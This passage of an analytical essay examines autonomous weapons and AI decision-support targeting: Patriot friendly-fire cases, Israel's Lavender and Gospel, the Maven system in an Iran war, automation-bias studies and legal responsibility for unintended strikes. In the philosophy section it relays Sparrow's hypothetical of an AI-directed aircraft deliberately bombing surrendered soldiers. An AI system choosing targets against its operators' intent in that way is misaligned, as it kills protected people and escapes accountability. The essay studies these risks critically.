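| Night, 20 farm vehicles, but the tanks have left | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

If the officer waits for dark, the expected number of wrong strikes falls by a factor of 25. To get the same reduction during the day, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.08 per cent. So Wood is right that choosing where and when to use a weapon can matter as much as its sensor in making it serve its user's purpose.

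But the benefit depends on the officer's estimate of the traffic. If ten times as many farmers are out as the officer expected, the weapons will hit ten times as many of them. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers call this a label shift, meaning that the mix of objects changes but each kind looks the same as before. The recogniser works as well as before on each vehicle, so testing it would not reveal the problem. The case in the last row is worse in a way, because the officer could gain nothing while a farm vehicle or two is hit, and the weapons can't report that the tanks have gone.

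Requiring two sensors to agree appears to work best in the table, but that figure assumes the sensors' mistakes are unrelated. A combine harvester is heavy, loud and hot. If it sets off the radar by mistake, it will probably set off the microphone too, so the second sensor will add much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is an average, and the rate can also vary widely with the type of vehicle and the conditions. The weapon might never mistake a small tractor for a tank but mistake half of all combines, so that a group of 20 combines would suffer ten wrong strikes on average. The rate may also rise in the dark if the weapon relies on a camera and was trained mostly on daytime pictures. If it rose to 10 per cent, the 20 vehicles out at night would suffer two wrong strikes on average instead of 0.4. An officer who picks a quiet hour should check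 that the sensor also works at that hour.

### Two aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the official inquiries explain unusually well how a weapon's settings can defeat its users' purpose. Patriot sorts the objects its radar detects by flight path and other features. In its semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, as Welsh described, but in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the automatic mode was a poor fit for lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

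A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on many models from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have covered only what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification transponder, which should have answered Patriot's signal with a coded reply, had a fault that the cockpit probably did not display. The Patriot battery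 had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. The crew had also trained to react fast and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and Patriot would have reclassified it.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command put more weight on the transponder and found no negligence. Both explanations can be true, since either a working transponder or a narrower description of Patriot's targets would have saved the aircraft. But only the description shows a gap between what Patriot was set to do and what it was meant to do. Its software correctly measured the Tornado's flight and applied its rule. The Australian Army, which studied the case, concluded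 that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Hawley reports, radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker to search for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

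Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed, and that the centre then ordered the launch. On that account, the people involved intended the launch but had misidentified the target. On Hawley's account, the officer's words had an effect the officer did not intend, because of a precaution adopted ten days earlier to prevent accidents. Either way, the three units' agreement gave much less assurance than three independent identifications would have.

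The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the shootdowns on poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Its figures also give a real example of the farm-vehicle problem. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent per flight, and the rate per radar observation was lower still because many batteries could observe each flight. But those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements.

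### What a test can establish

Testers can measure how often a weapon errs in the conditions they test, but measuring rare errors takes a large test. If a weapon passes 300 farm vehicles without a false alarm, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. (At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of no error in 300 tries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.) A 1 per cent rate would mean about five wrong strikes among 500 farm vehicles. To show that the rate is below 0.08 per cent, the weapon would have to pass about 3,750 vehicles without a mistake. A thousand images of the same tractor provide little more evidence than one, so the 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used, which came from 80 videos, are a smaller test than they seem.

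The calculation also assumes that the vehicles in the test resemble those in the war. Engineers can use a Harpy's list of signals to predict what it will do in cases they never tried, but they can't do this reliably with a large neural network. Good results on sand and grass are weak evidence that the network will work on snow, and a version retrained for snow needs testing on sand again.

One remedy is a second program that detects images unlike the training pictures and makes the weapon hold fire. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such tools by how well they detect a change and how long they take. The delay could be decisive for a weapon, because a drone covers its last few hundred metres in seconds. Such a program would help most against unfamiliar weather or terrain. It would not catch a family beside a radar, or a field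 with more combines than the officer expected, because those scenes look ordinary.

Tests before launch cannot show what will happen on the ground afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, point out that civilians may enter the area a Harpy NG drone is searching, or the enemy may deliberately do something surprising. Testers can establish how the drone would behave in either case, but the officer can only guess how likely either is on a given mission.

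Weapons that affect one another are even harder to predict. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. An army can simulate its own drones together, but it cannot test them against the enemy's drones, whose software is secret and may have changed recently. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Noel Sharkey has long warned that such encounters would be hard to predict and too fast for people to control.

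Tests also do no good if nobody acts on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that no robust fix had followed. Hawley writes that incidents like those of 2003 had occurred in operational tests beforehand and still occurred in them years later, particularly when events departed from the script.

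### Soldiers also make mistakes

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also make mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since 2004 that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because fear, anger and the wish to survive don't affect them.

There are many examples of human error. *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (Rhem, 2001) reports that in March 2001 a Navy pilot on a training range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for the target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it, killing six people. On the day that Patriot destroyed the Tornado, American A-10 pilots fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) states that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. In a third incident that the Defense Science Board examined,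 the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. On 4 December 2026 the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

These cases show that a human decision does not guarantee a reliable strike. They do not show that machines would do better, because a list of accidents leaves out how many chances people and machines each had to cause one. A fair comparison would give both the same task in the same place, with the same information, and count the wrong targets they hit. It would also count the targets they missed, because a weapon that never fires hits no wrong targets.

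It would also have to compare whole ways of fighting, since people and machines cause most errors together. When three American F-15s were shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, early reports disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery was responsible, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Even if a Patriot was responsible, the error would not be purely the machine's, as the Tornado inquiry shows. An air force needs to know whether crews using the Patriot's automatic mode shoot down fewer friendly aircraft than the same crews without it, while stopping as many missiles. Similarly, the officer in D-14 should compare the anti-tank weapon with the available alternatives, which may include only artillery that can't recognise anything.

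Soldiers and drones with the same average error rate can still differ in how many of them make the same mistake at once. If a tired soldier mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, the soldier in the next field may not, whereas a thousand drones with the same software are all liable to make that mistake on the first day of the harvest. But engineers who find the fault can correct all thousand drones at once, which no one can do with soldiers.

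The number of strikes matters too. If drones make half as many errors per strike as pilots, but are so cheap that an army carries out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes will rise by half. The army could then truthfully call its drones more accurate than its pilots even though the drones killed more civilians.

The evidence for such a comparison is also uneven. Inquiries into the Patriot cases were thorough partly because air forces count their aircraft and the dead were allied airmen. When a drone without a radio link destroys a tractor behind enemy lines, its own side may record the tractor as a tank. Devitt's proposal that machines keep records for later review would help if the records survived the explosion or left the drone before it, and if somebody examined soldiers' mistaken strikes on farmers as carefully as those by machines.

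## Whether approving a machine's target is a human decision

When decision-support software proposes targets and an officer approves each strike, an army can claim that a human decided on every attack. Wood still thinks such software threatens human purpose more than a missile that nobody can call back does. Whether Wood is right depends on how much the officer adds to the machine's proposal, and the wars in Gaza and Iran provide some evidence about that.

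### From phone records to a ranked list

Wood and colleagues describe Israel's Lavender system as essentially a database of people. It combines patterns of phone calls, messaging data, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. The exact method is secret, but a system of this kind has to work roughly like this:

1. Software gathers the records and links them to a person, for instance by matching a phone number to a name.
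2. It turns the records into features, such as how often the phone calls numbers that known fighters use.
3. A model scores each person by how closely their features resemble those of people whom analysts have already labelled as fighters.
4. Everyone whose score is above a threshold goes on a list, with the highest scores at the top. People set the threshold.
5. An officer approves or rejects each name.
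6. Staff or other software locate the person and choose a weapon.

People could check any of these steps, but each check needs different information. For example, a taxi driver might have two fighters as regular passengers, phone them both often, and have moved house three times since the bombing began. An officer who sees only a score of 87 out of 100 has no reason to reject the driver's name, but one who reads the driver's messages to them may find that they are all about fares.

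Frequent house moves may have been a useful clue before the war, but they mean little once bombing has driven most families from their homes. Even careful study of the driver's file would not reveal this problem. Someone who understood both the model and the war would have to notice it and change the model.

The threshold probably affects more people than any single approval does. If commanders run short of targets, somebody can lower it from 85 to 75. This adds weaker cases to the list, though an officer still approves every name.

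### Lavender and Gospel

In April, +972 Magazine (2024) published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, reports that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and listed up to 37,000 of them.

According to the officers' account in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking why the system had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was male. They knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex could not have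 removed any of the men.

Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Wood and colleagues list drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements among its inputs. The Conversation quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". The Israeli military has been more open about Gospel than about Lavender. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military says Gospel helps identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, or over 300 a day, but it has not published how many Gospel proposed.

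The Israeli military denied much of the Lavender report in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that the database was a list of people officers may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

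Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what happened after the machine's initial analysis. The military described what its directives require, whereas the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both accounts of the approvals may be true. Their accounts of the scores are harder to reconcile, since a system that rates how likely people are to be militants is making a prediction. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't settle such questions without full access to the systems, though it interprets the available evidence as showing more interest in speed than in accuracy.

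### Maven in the Iran war

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to sort through drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and mark them with a yellow box. The user selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the models' labels. A language model, until now Anthropic's Claude, lets users ask questions in ordinary English.

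Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. He also cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told reporters that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but DefenseScoop notes that he did not name any AI system. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well the system had performed.

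Other claims rest on anonymous sources or second-hand reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter for its report that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after engineers added language models, up from fewer than 100 before it had AI. The 5,000 figure counts targets processed rather than struck. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day.

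One of those strikes destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts are higher. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

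Later reports described a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

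These reports are compatible. People failed to update a record, and the software passed the old label on to officers as part of a recommendation. An officer who spent an hour with the same record would still have approved the strike. A second source, such as a recent photograph or a public map, might have saved the school. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* makes the general point that oversight may be an illusion if the human relies on the same inputs as the machine.

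Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. At those rates, an analyst who simply accepted Maven's labels would have done much worse than one who ignored them. CSIS believes Maven has improved dramatically since then. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose during the early use of Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. The rise could have other causes, but it does not support the hope that such software will spare civilians by itself.

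### Minutes for each target

Neither government has published how many people approve targets, but one can estimate how much time they might have. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. According to CSIS, it matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose 20 approvers work in two 12-hour shifts, ten at a time, and only review targets.

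| Targets per day | Basis | Time for each, ten on duty | Time for each, one on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Low end of the later pace in Iran | 48 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 500 | High end of the later pace | 29 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 | First day of the war | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | Maven's reported capacity | 2.9 minutes | 17 seconds |

The last column matters even when there are many analysts. If every target also needs a lawyer's approval and only one lawyer is on duty, that lawyer has 1.4 minutes for each target on the first day.

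The figures may make the first day look worse than it was, because planners had probably prepared many of those targets long before. But targets prepared long before are more likely to be based on old records.

Rudaw repeats a comparison by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who said that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to prepare a thousand targets in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. If the analysts worked 40 hours a week, each target took between 52 and 104 hours of work. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks has about ten minutes for each. Sankar has a product to sell and meant the comparison as praise, but it also shows how much less human attention each target receives.

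The same calculation suggests that Israel had time for longer checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could get through 37,000 names in 26 days. At ten minutes each, the work would take 26 officers about a month, which a large army can surely manage. A full day on each name would need more than 1,200 officers for the same month, so a thorough investigation of everybody may have been out of reach. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argues that people remained central to the bombing, and the choice of 20 seconds over ten minutes is a good example. Whoever made that choice had more influence over who died than the officer who did the checking.

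### What experiments show about deference

Time helps only if people use it to reject the machine's mistakes. Psychologists test this by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow its wrong advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without a computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

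*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The memory task was hard, which gave them good reason to want help.

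The largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), found a more complicated pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and could change their answer after a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as more competent to some participants and less competent to others. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

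None of these participants was a targeting officer. Officers know their subject, answer for their mistakes and may have watched the software fail in training, so they may defer to it less. But unlike students in a laboratory, they may be tired or under attack, and Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that automation bias grows under stress. Professional skill doesn't seem to remove the bias. In a simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the other instruments showed that the engine was normal.

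Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course on AI could leave officers at the curve's worst point, where they know enough to trust the software but not enough to doubt it. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

### Is a list worse than a missile?

Wood argues that an officer who launches a weapon that can't be recalled has to think the attack through first, while an officer reviewing a machine's list of targets starts from the machine's answer. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendations can make people more inclined to accept them, even when the decision formally rests with a human. For example, a screen might show a yellow box labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility, high priority", or it might show "building, use last confirmed ten years ago". Both could be accurate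 summaries of the same record, but only the second would make most officers question the target.

The Minab strike supports Wood's claim. The missiles apparently flew to the coordinates that officers had set, so they worked by the standards of a weapons test. The strike went wrong before launch, in a process that involved people at every stage.

The claim is weaker if it is meant to rank machines in general. An officer can reject a name on a list, but once a missile is beyond recall, nobody can stop it from hitting the wrong building. A careful officer who spends an hour on each name also puts more human judgement into a strike than one who hurriedly launches a drone with its default settings.

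A machine's proposals can also lead a campaign away from its purpose even when every target is correct. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible. The systems don't address whether more strikes will bring victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused hitting more targets with winning. A thousand strikes could each hit a real missile battery or command post and still do little for the campaign's political aim. Officers who review targets one at a time have no occasion to ask whether the strikes serve that aim.

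Bode argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, is distributed between people and machines and arises from their interaction, so she thinks it is wrong to ask whether the human or the machine decided. In the taxi driver's case, analysts labelled the examples, engineers chose the features, a commander set the threshold, the software produced a score of 87 and an officer had 20 seconds to look at it. A change in any of these could have saved the driver. Bode therefore places each practice on a spectrum by how much room it leaves for human judgement, and warns that a human added at the end may be "ornamental".

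Wood would deny that the software makes any choice, but this matters less than it seems because Wood and Bode agree that the officer's part can shrink to almost nothing. Bode's account better explains how that happens when many people and programs are involved. It is less helpful in deciding how small a part is too small, which she leaves armies and governments to judge case by case. She suggests that they may worry less about machines that process data than about those that nominate targets. The school in Minab is a reason to be careful with that advice, since the fatal mistake was an out-of-date database entry. Wood and colleagues observe that the two kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes.

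### Restoring judgement

Defenders of the software reply that bad procedures cause these problems and better ones can fix them. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, staff would have about 33 times as long to think about each one. But if commanders asked for 33 times as many targets, staff would have no more time for each than before. Judging by the numbers from Iran, commanders seem to have mostly chosen more targets over more time for each.

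Experiments give some support to changing the interface. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people replaced ingredients in meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. They followed its mistakes less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs least, so officers who could choose their interface would probably pick one that showed the recommendation immediately. Replacing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, but an army could easily try having officers record a judgement from the raw intelligence before they see the machine's score.

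The evidence for training is weaker. In a widely cited 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn's results give slightly more reason for hope about people who know a great deal about AI, though armies may struggle to find enough of them.

Software could also help people question targets. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, though someone would have needed time to look at the warning. It would not help the taxi driver, because a map cannot show that a person is innocent.

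An army could test whether its officers' approval affects which targets are struck. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners examine and record how many the screeners miss. A targeting staff could similarly plant false targets among the machine's proposals, such as a school with an outdated military label, and remove them before any strike. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. If officers reject 80 of those, their review substantially changes what is struck, but if they reject only five, the list of strikes is almost the same as the machine's list, even though officers approved it.

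## Who is responsible when a weapon does what nobody intended

When an officer approves a strike proposed by a machine, even hastily, at least one identifiable person is responsible for it. There may be no such person when a weapon with no radio link hits something its user never meant it to hit. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible because nobody intended it or could have foreseen it.

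### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but that if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Matthias infers that responsibility requires control, and that users have control only if they know what the machine will do. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be responsible for what such a machine does.

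One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker might be able to prove that the lift will approach its best performance in the long run, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic and wanted morality and law to adapt.

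Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the idea into an argument against using such machines in war. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial. The argument has four premises:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
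2. The programmers can't answer for them, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer of the risk, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose the target and its orders only influenced that choice.
4. The machine can't, because being responsible means being open to punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.

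Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too young to bear the blame.

Critics of the conclusion attack different premises. Wood's view that a weapon only runs a program contradicts the claim that the machine chose the target. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, calls the assumptions behind Sparrow's argument incoherent. The argument does require an unusual machine, independent enough to excuse its commander but not enough to take the blame itself. Child soldiers suggest that this combination is possible, though most people blame the adults who sent them.

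Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war, but reject the premise about the commander. They think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead spreads responsibility along the military chain of command, so it need not all fall on one programmer or officer. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller rejects the premise that someone must answer for every action. Bo (2025) reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that Heller thinks a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when soldiers fight.

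Agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever a weapon does is useful because it settles who must explain what went wrong, but it doesn't make that person guilty. A minister may resign over a rail crash they couldn't have prevented, but few people would think it fair to imprison them for it.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than the title of his paper suggests. He accepted that people who use long-range artillery take responsibility for stray shells when they decide to fire, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough for the same to apply. He listed the BAT, an American munition that found tanks by their sound, among those weapons. The anti-tank weapon in D-14 is not very different from the BAT.

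### What makes a mistake a war crime

The legal question is narrower than the philosophical one. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that an officer or programmer who helped cause an unlawful attack is not necessarily criminally responsible for it, because a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind.

Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes generally require a person to have acted "wilfully", which courts have usually taken to mean intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means accepting that harm might happen without being certain that it will, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, seems stricter. Unless another provision applies, it requires "intent and knowledge", and a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that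 it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers dispute whether recklessness meets that standard. An officer who attacked despite seeing a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian vehicle might therefore be convicted by the Yugoslavia tribunal, which accepted recklessness, but acquitted by the International Criminal Court.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes they didn't order, if they had effective control over the subordinate who committed them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is about human subordinates, and Crootof shows that it fits machines badly. A weapon has no state of mind, so it can't commit the crime that the commander is supposed to have prevented, and nobody can punish it afterwards. The law doesn't yet treat a capable machine like a lieutenant, though Hepworth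 and colleagues may want commanders to.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, nevertheless uses the doctrine as a model. Miller would require weapons to be designed so that commanders can understand them, limit where and when they operate, and investigate when they do something unexpected. A commander who failed to take the necessary measures could be criminally liable. These duties are sensible, but they make commanders answer for their own conduct with a dangerous tool, which is different from answering for someone else's crime.

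### What a state owes without a guilty person

A state can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime. It must make full reparation for any violation attributable to it, which may mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. Crootof thinks attribution should be simple for autonomous weapons, because whatever the weapon does counts as an act of the state that fielded it.

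Collecting compensation is harder. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

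The families of the dead cannot bring a case to the International Court of Justice themselves, so they need a government willing to sue, as Iran's was. The court can hear a case only if both states consent, and in 2016 just 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. The United States, Russia, China and France had not.

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty, but only if the attack broke the law. If the attack was lawful, the state owes no reparation.

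### One bulldozer, three cases

The officer in D-14 has a weapon that finds tanks reliably but mistakes bulldozers for them. In each of the following cases, the weapon destroys a bulldozer and kills the driver.

**The officer knew of a building site nearby.** Pictures from that morning showed people working near the tanks, and the officer launched during working hours anyway. The officer is the obvious person to hold responsible for the death. If they were practically certain that the weapon would hit a bulldozer, they had the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. If they only accepted the risk, the dispute about recklessness could decide the case. They might also argue that the attack was lawful because the tanks were important enough to justify the expected harm. If that argument fails, the state owes reparation too. Any gap in responsibility here comes from a treaty's wording and would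 be the same if the officer had used artillery.

**The officer had checked and found no site.** They had studied recent pictures, asked about roadworks and waited until dark. At nine that evening, a contractor brought in a bulldozer to clear a blocked drain. Nobody committed a crime, and the attack was probably lawful, so the state owes nothing and the driver's family bears the loss. If the officer had relied on last month's map, the army could discipline them for carelessness, but a war crimes prosecution would probably still fail.

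**A software fault sent the weapon outside its search area.** The officer knew about the site and drew the search area to exclude it, but the weapon crossed the boundary and found the bulldozer. The officer did what a careful person should do. The programmers are criminally liable only if they acted wilfully, and a coding error is hardly wilful. Investigators would look for a tester who had seen the fault and kept quiet, or a senior commander who had passed on an inaccurate assessment of the weapon. If they found neither, no individual would be held responsible for the death.

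The state may not even have to pay in this third case. Crootof would attribute the weapon's act to the state. But Miller thinks there is probably no violation when a guidance error sends a satellite-guided bomb into a civilian object. If the same is true of the anti-tank weapon, the state owes nothing, although its equipment killed a civilian in a place that its officer had ruled out.

Miller denies that this is a loophole, because an error can be unforeseeable only once. After the first accident, commanders have to find the cause and try to prevent another, and those who carry on regardless may be criminally liable. That works well for the area limit, since engineers can probably reproduce the fault and correct it. It works less well for image recognition. If a weapon mistakes a combine for a tank in August and a snowplough for a tank in January, those might be the same fault or two different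 ones. Crootof, citing Human Rights Watch, asks whether one robot's failure puts commanders on notice about every robot with the same software, or about other kinds of failure. Miller accepts that if nobody can explain an accident, the army may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

### Three remedies

States could hold the deploying commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, regardless of what the commander intended. Victims would then know whom to blame, and commanders would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before a launch. The main objection, from Sparrow, is that the rule would punish people for things they couldn't control. Bo mentions aviation research which found that pilots remained responsible even as automation took over control of the flight. A softer rule would punish only negligence, but Crootof thinks fatal carelessness is so common in war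 that this rule would make every commander a war criminal, and the label would lose its meaning.

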